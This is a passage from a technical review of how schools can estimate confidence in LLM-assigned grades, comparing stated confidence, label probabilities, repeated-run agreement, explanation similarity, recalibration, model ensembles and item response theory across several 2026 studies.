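Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, often called logprobs, for their newer models. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* notes that the available parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the GPT-5 series error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," but did get logprobs from GPT-5.1. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has withheld logprobs for its reasoning models since o1-preview.

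Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field, which would hold token probabilities, as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the service silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a request for token probabilities may return none without an error. A user in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports getting token probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

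Forum posts are weak evidence, and support for returning probabilities changes between releases, so a school should test the exact model it plans to use. A school that runs an open-weight model itself can get the probabilities, but an outside host may not return them. *Cherry-pick Override* had to use a second host to get them for GPT-OSS-120B. The two hosts returned different verdicts on 62 of 279 cases, even though both were given the same prompts and set to pick the most probable token each time. A school that took grades from one host and confidence scores from another could therefore attach the scores to the wrong grades.

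### Grading the same answer several times

Repeated runs need only the grades themselves. The software sends the same prompt several times and lets the model choose tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness: at low values the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks others more often. Li and colleagues describe four ways to summarize the grades. One just counts how many different grades appear. The other three, restated here so that they can be compared, are:

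- majority share = runs that gave the commonest grade ÷ all runs
- entropy = −Σ *p*(*g*) × ln *p*(*g*), where *p*(*g*) is the share of runs that gave grade *g*
- gap = share of the commonest grade − share of the second commonest

A high share or gap means high confidence, and high entropy means low confidence. The table shows these measures for four possible sets of marks on the spoon answer.

| Marks in five runs | Majority share | Entropy | Gap |
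|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 |

The last two rows have the same majority share, but entropy and the gap differ on which is more doubtful. Entropy is higher in the last row because the marks are more scattered. The gap is smaller in the row above because a single mark, 1, comes closer in frequency to the majority mark. None of the measures accounts for the distance between marks, so three 4s and two 3s score the same as three 4s and two 0s. With only two permitted grades, all three measures rank answers in the same order, and five runs can produce only three levels of confidence.

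Each run is a separate call, so five runs cost about five times as much as one. Li and colleagues warn that entropy in particular is noisy with so few runs. In a variant used by Cong and colleagues, the model grades once at a temperature of 0.1, then again at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. The score is the share of later runs that match the first grade. This variant isn't always possible with commercial reasoning models. According to a developer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, users generally can't set the temperature on OpenAI's reasoning models, although they can on GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. When the temperature can't be set, a school can still repeat the prompt, but it can't control how much the runs vary.

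Running the model several times on the same answer shows whether its grade is stable. If small random differences in wording change the grade, the answer is probably near the boundary between two grades or the rubric is unclear. Repeated runs don't detect errors that the model makes every time. If the model marks "the cold gets into your hand" as correct in all five runs, the wrong grade gets a perfect confidence score.

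Errors on which every run agrees are common. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the five runs agreed on 89.5% of grades, but average accuracy for each dataset and model size was at most 78.3%, so at least 21.7% of grades were wrong. Only 10.5% of grades had a split vote, so even if all of those were wrong, at least 11.2% of all grades were both unanimous and wrong. More than half of the errors therefore had the highest possible confidence, and no threshold on agreement could have flagged them for review.

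### Comparing the written reasons

Runs that agree on a grade may give different reasons for it. Li and colleagues have the model explain each grade, measure how similar the explanations are, and treat low similarity as a sign of doubt. The simplest of their measures averages the similarity over all pairs of runs:

- uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between pairs of explanations

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that two explanations share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose three runs all give the spoon answer two marks, with these reasons:

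- Run A: "explains conduction correctly"
- Run B: "explains conduction but reverses the flow"
- Run C: "understands conduction"

A and B share two of seven words, a similarity of 0.29. A and C share one of four (0.25), and B and C share one of seven (0.14). The average is 0.23, so the uncertainty is 0.77. The three grades are identical, so comparing only the grades would show no uncertainty. Run B's reason mentions the student's mistake, but the run still gave full marks. Comparing the reasons may reveal this problem.

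Counting words can also mislead, as the example shows: A and C mean nearly the same thing, yet A is closer to B, even though B contradicts A. Li and colleagues therefore also test two measures based on meaning. One converts each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. The other uses a separate model to estimate whether each sentence in one explanation follows from a sentence in the other. Five explanations form ten pairs, so if each explanation has four sentences, checking every sentence against those in the other explanations, in both directions, takes 320 comparisons in addition to the five grading calls. Explanations of right and wrong grades also tend to resemble each other, because they discuss the same question and answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, counting grades worked better on average than comparing explanations.

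A model's reasons can still include evidence that its verdict ignores. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override*, models listed the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. Finding such conflicts requires reading the reasons, because all five runs could list the same objection and ignore it.

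### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration uses human-graded answers to turn raw scores into better estimates of accuracy. Temperature scaling applies to label probabilities. It divides the log-probability of every permitted grade by a constant *T* and normalizes again, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T*:

- adjusted probability of grade *g* = *p*(*g*)^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *p*(*h*)^(1/*T*), summed over all permitted grades *h*

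The temperature that controls randomness uses the same formula, but there it affects which tokens the model writes. In recalibration, it changes only the reported confidence. For the spoon answer, the results are:

| Mark | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 (unchanged) | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Two marks is still the most probable grade in every column, because dividing the log-probabilities by a positive number doesn't change which is largest. The LLM's grade for this answer is therefore wrong at every temperature.

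Changing the temperature *T* can change which of two answers has the higher top probability. Suppose that at *T* = 1 one answer has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for its three possible marks, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At *T* = 0.5 their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

Raikote and colleagues chose *T* by trying every value from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.001 on a calibration set and keeping the one with the lowest ECE.

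| Questions | Fitted *T* | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.094 |
| SciEntsBank | 1.170 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Engineering | 1.816 | 0.097 | 0.046 |

The paper describes its models as heavily overconfident before calibration, but the temperature of 0.337 for the data-mining questions raises confidence, so the scores for those questions must have been too low. A raw probability of 0.70 for the spoon answer would become 0.97 with the data-mining temperature and 0.54 with the engineering one. With a threshold of 0.85, the grade would stand in the first case and go to a teacher in the second, so a school can't safely use a temperature from another exam. Temperatures in this range also don't help much with the extreme probabilities that follow written reasoning. With two permitted grades, *T* = 2 lowers 0.99998 only to 0.996.

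Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an earlier type of classifier, needs only one score per grade, so it also works for stated confidence and agreement. It passes the score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

- adjusted confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The software fits *a* and *b* to the right and wrong grades in the calibration set. Suppose it finds *a* = 5 and *b* = −3. The stated confidence of 8 for the spoon answer, or 0.78 after rescaling, becomes 0.71. A 9 drops from 0.89 to 0.81, and a 10 from 1.00 to 0.88. A threshold of 0.85, which used to accept 9s and 10s, now accepts only 10s. If the school lowers the threshold to 0.80, it accepts the same grades as before.

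When only two grades are permitted, temperature scaling always leaves the more probable one with at least 0.5, but Platt scaling can push it below that. With the same curve, a stated confidence of 6 becomes 0.44, which for a yes-or-no grade would mean that the opposite grade is more likely to be correct. Software that accepts or declines the original grade would send this one to a person, but software that takes the grade from the adjusted probability would reverse it.

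## Which confidence signals best separate right grades from wrong ones?

Three studies from 2026 compared confidence signals on graded student work and reached different conclusions. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend asking the model to state its confidence. Cong and colleagues got the lowest calibration error from agreement between repeated runs, but better results overall from a score that combines several signals with human grades. Li and colleagues found that the entropy of repeated grades worked best on average. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things and obtained the confidence signals in different ways. All the signals were poor at ranking right grades above wrong ones where AUROC figures are available for each.

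### Stated confidence has the lowest raw calibration error

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared confidence scores, without recalibration, from seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters on RiceChem, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, versus 0.229 for agreement between five runs and 0.235 for label probability. It also had the lowest ECE for both small and large models on every dataset.

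All three signals were overconfident, and stated confidence did better mainly because its scores were lower. The five repeated runs agreed on 89.5% of grades, split four to one on 6.1% and split three to two on 4.5%, so their average confidence was about 0.97. The majority grade was right about 74% of the time, and the gap of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.229. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.166 and an accuracy of 74%. Since ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the average stated score was at most about 0.91. That is at least 0.06 below the average for repeated runs, and the ECE is also about 0.06 lower.

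The way the model's replies were converted to a scale from 0 to 1 might explain some of the advantage over repeated runs. Reading a 9 as 0.9 and an 8 as 0.8 would have raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, so using the researchers' formula instead of this simpler one explains little of the advantage. But if the lowest reply had meant 0.5, a coin toss, instead of 0, a 9 would have become 0.94 and an 8 would have become 0.89. Those scores are higher by 0.06 and 0.11, which is enough to eliminate the advantage.

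Recalibrating with graded answers can remove much of the overconfidence from any of these signals. The lower ECE therefore matters most to a school that has no graded answers and must use the raw scores, but an average error of 0.166 is too large to rely on those scores without recalibration.

### The same signals rank grades poorly

AUROC is more relevant to a gate, and stated confidence no longer has a clear lead on that measure. The table shows the averages that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report for three small models and four large ones.

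| Models and dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement of five runs | Label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RiceChem | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.565 |
| Small, SciEntsBank | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.577 |
| Small, Beetle | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.557 |
| Large, RiceChem | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.644 |
| Large, SciEntsBank | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.657 |
| Large, Beetle | 0.635 | 0.539 | 0.618 |

Averaged over all seven models and three datasets, stated confidence and label probability both score 0.61, and agreement between runs scores 0.56. These signals separate right grades from wrong ones so weakly that people must still check most grades to meet a strict error target.

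For the large models, label probability beat stated confidence on RiceChem and SciEntsBank. It also produced the study's highest AUROC, 0.728, with Qwen3-80B-Instruct on SciEntsBank. The paper's paired comparisons cover ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so an AUROC difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between these two signals is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

The label probabilities also show that calibration has little to do with ranking. For the large models on Beetle, accuracy was 73.2% and ECE was 0.262. If the scores were overconfident throughout, the average label probability was about 0.99, so nearly every grade had a probability close to 1. The wrong grades still tended to have very slightly lower probabilities, so a gate can use these scores if the software keeps enough decimal places to tell 0.999 from 0.9999.

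The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of signal. On RiceChem, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.690 for GPT-OSS-120B but 0.527, barely better than chance, for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model's ECE there was 0.166, exactly the average for stated confidence across the study, so ECE alone would not have revealed the problem.

The relation between stated confidence and accuracy also seems to vary across answers. The researchers tested whether features of the text changed the relation between confidence and accuracy. On RiceChem, the median effect in standardized units was 0.246 for stated confidence, 0.075 for label probability and 0.047 for agreement between runs. A school that sets one threshold on stated confidence for a whole exam may therefore get different error rates on different kinds of answers.

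### Why unanimous votes carry so little information

Agreement between runs had little chance of separating right grades from wrong ones well, because 89.5% of votes were unanimous. Even if every split vote had been on a wrong grade, most wrong grades would still have had unanimous votes and tied with the right ones, so AUROC would have been only about 0.70.

The actual figure of 0.56 is much lower, because many right grades also had split votes. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that unanimous grades were right about 76% of the time and split ones about half the time. If a school sent every split vote to a teacher, the error rate among the remaining grades would fall only from about 26% to 24%, and the voting would take five times as many calls to the model.

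Agreement between repeated runs ranked grades slightly worse for the large models than for the small ones, while the other two signals ranked grades better for the large models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a similar pattern on harder material. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On a shared set of science questions, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82 on average) but were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

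We can't infer much about grading from that error rate, because grading is usually much easier than these questions. But the explanation probably applies to grading too. As a model becomes more consistent, its agreement scores cluster at the top of the scale, leaving few differences to rank by. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini scored answers about music, one way of prompting it gave highly similar scores on every run but agreed less with teachers than another.

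### Recalibration puts repeated runs ahead

Cong and colleagues tested one model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers, of which human graders had marked 1,917 as correct. They used 10% of the answers for calibration and the rest for testing. They applied Platt scaling to every signal, which should have removed most of the general overconfidence that dominated the other study's ECE figures.

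| Score, after recalibration | Brier score | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Label probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined score, without similar answers | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined score, with similar answers | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Among the single signals, agreement between runs now has the lowest ECE and Brier score, but its lead over stated confidence is small. Neither signal does much better than reporting the same confidence for every grade. The model graded 70.4% of the answers correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.704 would have given a Brier score of 0.704 × 0.296, or 0.208. Agreement between runs improves on that by 0.022 and stated confidence by 0.014, while label probability does worse.

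The comparison is fair even though Cong and colleagues convert each score into the probability that the student's answer is correct. For a machine grade of "incorrect", the conversion subtracts both the confidence and the outcome from 1, so the squared difference between them stays the same.

The conversion changes AUROC, so this study's values aren't comparable with those from Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues. Within the study, label probability had the lowest AUROC, and agreement and stated confidence did moderately well.

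### A combined score that learns from similar answers

The best results in the table come from a score that uses evidence from outside the LLM. Cong and colleagues suspected that some answers are hard to grade because they are ambiguous, and that human graders give mixed grades to answers that mean nearly the same thing as an ambiguous one.

To measure it, they converted each answer in the calibration set into an embedding and grouped answers with similar embeddings. Within each group, they calculated the entropy of the human grades, scaled so that 0 means all the grades are the same and 1 means an even split. For example, a group of 12 answers has an entropy of 1 if 6 are marked correct, 0.81 if 9 are, and 0 if all or none are. They then gave each new answer the entropy of the group with the nearest center.

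A group's grades can have high entropy because the embedding misses a difference between answers, even when people would find each answer easy to grade. For example, "current flows from the battery to the bulb" and "current flows from the bulb to the battery" might have similar embeddings, although only one matches the rubric. Entropy can also be misleading for small groups. A group with one graded answer has an entropy of zero, however doubtful that answer is.

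Cong and colleagues then combined this entropy with the three LLM signals and the length of the answer, using a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees (here, 500). They trained it on the human grades in the calibration set to predict whether a student's answer was correct, and recalibrated its output with Platt scaling. When they rejected the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from 0.704 to about 0.900 on the rest, which is 60% coverage at about 10% risk.

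Most of the improvement from combining signals comes from the human grades given to similar answers. The best single signal has a Brier score of 0.186. Combining the LLM's signals with answer length lowers the score to 0.172, and adding the entropy of those human grades lowers it to 0.138.

### Does the combined score act as a second grader?

The random forest learns to predict the human grade, so its output could measure confidence in the LLM's grade or simply be another grade. Based on the published figures, it seems to serve largely as a second grade.

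Of 100 answers, the LLM grades about 70 correctly. The gate accepts 60, and at 90% accuracy 54 of those grades are right. That leaves about 16 right grades among the 40 rejected answers, or 41%. If the score only identified answers on which the LLM was guessing, about half of the rejected grades should be right. Since there are only two possible grades, software could reverse all 40 and get 59% of them right. Accuracy over all 100 answers would rise from 70% to about 78%, with no human review.

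The Brier score also suggests that the random forest was probably a better grader than the LLM it was checking. If a well-calibrated score gives an answer a probability *p* of being correct, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the more probable grade is wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is never more than twice *p*(1 − *p*). With a Brier score of 0.138, always choosing the more probable grade would be wrong at most about 27.6% of the time, whereas the LLM was wrong 29.6% of the time. This limit is approximate because the combined score isn't perfectly calibrated.

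The combined score can still be a reasonable way to choose which grades to review, since a school has good reason to ask a person when a second grader disagrees with the first. But the comparison with the other signals is uneven, because the combined score learned its ranking from about 456 graded answers, while stated confidence needs none. A school that has those answers might do better to use the random forest to help decide the grade, and then measure confidence in the result. Cong and colleagues trained the forest with and without the entropy of similar answers, but both versions used the LLM's signals, so it isn't clear how much the LLM contributed.

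The calibration answers were also a random sample from the same set as the test answers, so the combined score's advantage may shrink on a new question, which has no similar graded answers.

### Counting grades usually beats comparing reasons

Li and colleagues studied what a school should calculate from repeated grading runs. They compared 14 measures using 14 models, half of them commercial, and 14 grading questions in subjects including chemistry, earth science, essay writing and mathematics teaching. The marks ran from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4. Each model graded each answer five times, under three styles of prompt. For every combination of model, question and prompt, the researchers ranked the measures from 1 (best) to 14, then averaged each measure's ranks. A measure no better or worse than the others would average 7.5.

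| Measure | Rank on AUROC | Rank on C-index | Rank on stability of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the grades | 4.71 | 5.44 | 4.51 |
| Majority share | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| Gap between the two commonest grades | 5.20 | 5.67 | 6.58 |
| Number of different grades | 5.86 | 6.55 | 6.26 |
| Reasons: shared words | 6.97 | 6.69 | 3.86 |
| Reasons: whether one follows from another | 7.66 | 7.74 | 7.01 |
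| Reasons: similarity of embeddings | 8.32 | 8.15 | 4.92 |
| Reasons: entropy after grouping by meaning | 9.95 | 9.70 | 12.84 |

The four measures based only on grade counts ranked in the top four on both AUROC and the C-index, which also accounts for the size of the error. Entropy and majority share are nearly tied, with entropy ahead by about a tenth of a rank. Average ranks also don't show how well the measures work, since entropy could rank first on a question with an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.55. The study didn't include stated confidence or label probability, so it can't show whether either would have beaten entropy.

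Among the methods that compare explanations, the simplest did best. It counts the words that two explanations share. More elaborate methods have done well on open-ended questions, where two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Grades don't have this problem because the same grade is always written the same way. Comparing explanations can also miss real doubt. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) describes a science answer on which human graders disagreed but the model's explanations were so alike that their entropy was zero.

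The ranking of the measures changed little with prompt style, somewhat more with the model, and most with the question. A measure that works well on a chemistry question may not be the best for the next question on the same exam paper.

Counting grades works best on average, but not for every model. In case studies, Li and colleagues tested their least accurate model, StableLM 2 1.6B, and their most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, on a set of school essays and on answers from the 2013 shared task that used Beetle and SciEntsBank. Counting grades worked best for StableLM, but comparing reasons worked best for Gemini. They explain that Gemini wrote more coherent and informative reasons, so differences between them meant more. They suggest comparing reasons instead once grading accuracy passes "a reasonable threshold", but they don't say what that threshold is.

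The evidence for that rule is thin, since it comes from only two models and two sets of answers. The rule is still plausible, because when a strong model's votes are almost always unanimous, its reasons may be the only part of the output that still varies. For the stronger model, though, the results depended heavily on how the researchers compared the reasons, so a school would have to test the method it planned to use.

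### How many runs are enough?

Li and colleagues also recalculated each measure as they increased the number of runs from two to five, to see how soon the ranking of answers stabilized. The number of shared words gave the most stable ranking, followed closely by entropy. The model affected stability much more than the question or the prompt did, so a number of runs that is enough for one model may be too few for another.

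One variant of the shared-words method changed less in value than any other measure as runs were added, but it averaged only eighth place on AUROC, so a stable measure isn't necessarily a useful one. The tests stopped at five runs and don't show whether ten or twenty would separate right grades from wrong ones any better. Using more than one of the grade-counting measures is unlikely to help because they were strongly correlated with each other.

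### Why the studies name different winners

The calibration findings of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues and of Cong and colleagues are compatible. Confidence scores from repeated runs are higher than stated confidence, so their raw calibration error is larger. Recalibration lowers the scores and removes this disadvantage.

The studies also sampled and scored the runs differently. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' majority vote has three levels of confidence, from 0.6 to 1. Cong and colleagues' count of later runs that match the first grade has six, from 0 to 1, because most or all of the later runs can disagree with the first. Cong and colleagues also used higher temperatures, which should produce more split votes. Both differences let the score rank answers more finely, although neither study tested how much they matter.

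The results for label probability are the hardest to reconcile, since it tied for first on AUROC in one study and came last in the other. The most likely explanation is that the teams measured it at different points. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured it where the model wrote its verdict, while Cong and colleagues measured it directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that an answer's probability can separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse than stated confidence does, depending on the text that comes before the answer. They took answers from five open-weight models on four sets of general-knowledge and science questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its probability. The probability had an average AUROC of 0.568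 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases.

The second reading ranked the answers better in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 8 of them, which of the two signals was better clearly changed. Most of the effect came from the prompt's instructions rather than the answer's exact position. Kim and Kang didn't study grading, and they didn't test what happens when the reading leaves out a model's reasoning. Still, the preceding text alone made a difference of 0.19, which is larger than any difference between signals in the AUROC table above. A school that uses label probability should read it in the same run that produced the grade, at the point where the grade appears.

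### Stated confidence can fail completely

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes little compute, and for the open-weight models in these tests it worked about as well as any other signal. Some newer models' numbers are useless, however. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each mark. Each model gave nearly the same number every time. Claude gave 62 in 56% of cases, Gemini 85 in 47% and GPT 78 in 39%.

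The confidence scores varied little, and that variation didn't help separate right grades from wrong ones. Claude's confidence had no correlation with the size of its error. For Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.11. The researchers dropped the confidence scores from their analysis.

Repeated runs would have been no better at separating right grades from wrong ones. When each model marked 165 of the assignments five times at a temperature of 0, GPT's marks for the same assignment had an average range of 1.5 points, and the other two models' marks had a range of about 0.1 points or less. The typical difference from the human mark was more than 7 points. A temperature of 0 suppresses variation, so these runs are weak evidence about higher temperatures. But all three models also gave weak work too many marks and strong work too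 few, and repetition can't reveal this shared bias. Cong and colleagues noticed something similar in their study of which short answers are hard to grade, where uncertain models often defaulted to an intermediate label.

These were long assignments with marks out of 100, so the results may not apply to a yes-or-no decision on one sentence. Confidence is much harder to define for a mark of 64 than for a verdict that the student mentioned heat conduction. Results on other educational assessments confirm that the choice of model matters. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude Haiku's average stated confidence was 0.909 when human graders agreed on a score and 0.833 when they were split. For Gemini Lite, the averages were 0.994 and 0.980. Both models were less confident on the contested answers, but Gemini Lite's averages were so close together that a threshold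 would have to fall within a very narrow range.

Before paying for any human grading, a school can check whether the model gives many answers the same confidence score by running it on a few hundred answers and counting how often each score appears. If most answers share one score, no threshold can separate them. Even if the scores are well spread, the school still needs reference grades to find out whether answers with high scores are graded more accurately than those with low scores.

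## Do several models, or statistics from the whole exam, give better warning of a wrong grade?

If a model makes the same mistake on every run, repeating the prompt won't reveal it. A second model might reveal the mistake, and so might the student's marks on the rest of the exam. Either check helps only if it is wrong on different answers from the first model.

Suppose two models each grade the same 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and each grades 800 of them correctly. A school accepts the grades on which the models agree and sends the other answers to a teacher.

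| Errors of the two models | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 640 | 40 | 320 | 68% | 5.9% |
| Half shared | 700 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 12.5% |
| All shared | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

With only two possible grades, two models that are both wrong always agree. If each has an error rate of *e*, and both are wrong on a share *s* of the answers, then:

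- risk among agreed grades = *s* ÷ (1 − 2(*e* − *s*))

If two models make independent errors, the risk of a wrong grade falls from 20% to 5.9% when they agree. If they make identical errors, the second model adds cost without reducing the risk. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since Cong and colleagues found that different models tend to misgrade the same answers.

### Three models on a programming course

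Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a system called SURE on 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises from a programming course for psychology students. Each answer earned between 0 and 1 point, in steps of 0.25. Three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b) each graded every answer 20 times. The confidence score was the share of these runs that gave the most common grade. The researchers also pooled the grades from all three models into an ensemble.

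For each of 56 configurations, they used the first assignment to find the confidence threshold with the best F1 score, which balances caught errors against needless reviews. The median of these thresholds was 0.7, and they used it for the other four assignments. When confidence was below 0.7, they replaced the machine's grade with one from a randomly chosen human grader. The reference grade was the one the human graders gave most often.

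Single runs gave marks that were much too low, and majority votes reduced this bias but did not remove it. Replacing the low-confidence grades improved accuracy further and cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%. With the ensemble, 70% to 90% of the students' grades fell within the range of the human graders' grades.

The ensemble produced more accurate grades than the single models but saved less time. In the February 2026 preprint's more detailed results, the ensemble typically saved 26% to 58% of grading time on the four later assignments, while single models sometimes saved more than 80%. The single models saved more partly because they gave many wrong grades with high confidence, so no person reviewed them. After review, the ensemble matched the reference grade on an estimated 93% of answers, compared with 91% to 95% for the human graders, 89% for gpt-oss-20b and 78% for gpt-4.1-nano.

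Review helped most with the largest errors. On one assignment, the ensemble's unreviewed votes put a student's grade 3.2 points on a ten-point scale outside the range of human grades. With review, the largest deviation on any of the four assignments was 0.4 points.

### Why one threshold suited the ensemble

The 0.7 threshold worked well for the ensemble but was too lenient for the single models. This may be because the threshold sends an answer to a person whenever one model in the ensemble consistently disagrees with the other two. If each model nearly always repeats its own grade, the ensemble's confidence is 1 when all three agree and about 0.67 when one disagrees. With a single model, an answer goes to a person only if at least 7 of the 20 runs differ from the most common grade.

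This would also explain why the ensemble's confidence scores formed two clusters, with most right grades in the upper one. If most of the warning comes from disagreement between models, one run of each might work nearly as well as 20, but Korthals and colleagues didn't test that.

They did test a more varied ensemble on the same four assignments. It combined gpt-5, then OpenAI's flagship, with Llama-3.3-70B and Codestral 25.01, a coding model. Each model graded every answer seven times. The table shows how many of the 46 students got a course grade within the human range.

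| Grader | Single run | Majority vote | With review | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 34 | 36 | 40 | about 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 8 | 18 | about 85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 | about 50% |
| All three | not applicable | 11 | 44 | about 40% |

With review, the ensemble put four more students within the human range than gpt-5 did, but one of the graders had to spend 432 minutes regrading instead of 52. More human grading would improve almost any system, and the study compares the systems at the same threshold rather than with the same amount of review. It therefore doesn't show whether adding the other models caught gpt-5's errors more efficiently than a stricter threshold on gpt-5 alone would have.

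The ensemble's votes were also much worse than gpt-5's own grades, because the two weaker models could outvote it. A school might do better to keep the strongest model's grade and use the others only to decide which answers need review.

Korthals and colleagues suggest that models such as gpt-5 might make human oversight unnecessary. Without review, gpt-5's majority votes put 10 of the 46 course grades outside the human range, by up to 0.6 points. Some courses could accept errors of that size, but they could decide whether a student close to the pass mark passes or fails.

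### Simulated review and programming tasks

The researchers reused grades and times that they had recorded while grading every answer, question by question, rather than regrading the flagged ones. A teacher who sees only the doubtful answers might need longer for each one. The study also chose a grader at random for each flagged answer, which averages out strictness and leniency. In a real course, one strict teacher might review them all.

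The reference grades favored the human graders as well. Three of the four later assignments had three graders, and when their grades tied, each tied grade counted as right. A human grade was therefore wrong only if the other two graders agreed on a different one. Setups that sent more answers to people benefited more from this rule.

Programming tasks also differ from short science answers because software can often test whether code works, but it can't test a pupil's explanation of evaporation. The researchers had also rewritten some rubrics after earlier grading errors. One rubric had required students to mention division by zero "explicitly", and GPT-4o misgraded 45% of the answers. After the researchers loosened the wording, the error rate across the newer models' configurations was 14%. The models had changed too, but the size of the drop suggests that a school should check its rubric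 before paying for a second model.

Models can also share errors because they all receive the same poor input. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested three models on photographs of students' work. In the most accurate model, 87% of the errors came from misreading the writing, often in blurred or rotated images. A second model would have to read the same photographs, so it might misread them too.

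Levine and colleagues did not find that some models were consistently strict and others lenient, a pattern they had also hoped to see because it would have made disagreements easier to interpret. For example, GPT-5.1 wrongly withheld 12% of rubric items and wrongly awarded 1% on one question, but wrongly withheld 1% and wrongly awarded 5% on another. Disagreement can still show that a grade is doubtful, but not which model is right.

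### Comparing a grade with the rest of the exam

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical model of how students' ability and the difficulty of questions affect marks. Like Cong and colleagues' combined score, it draws on other answers, but it can work without any human grades. Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, used it to predict each student's score on each rubric item and then measured how far the machine's score was from the prediction:

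- predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))
- gap = |machine's score − predicted score|

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Software estimates all three from the machine's grades for the whole exam. For an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, two invented students would get these results:

| Student | Predicted score | Gap if the machine gives 1 | Gap if the machine gives 0 |
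|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (*θ* = 1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weaker (*θ* = −1) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If the school accepts grades with a gap below 0.5, it accepts a mark for the stronger student and a zero for the weaker one. It sends the surprising grades, a zero for the stronger student or a mark for the weaker one, to a teacher.

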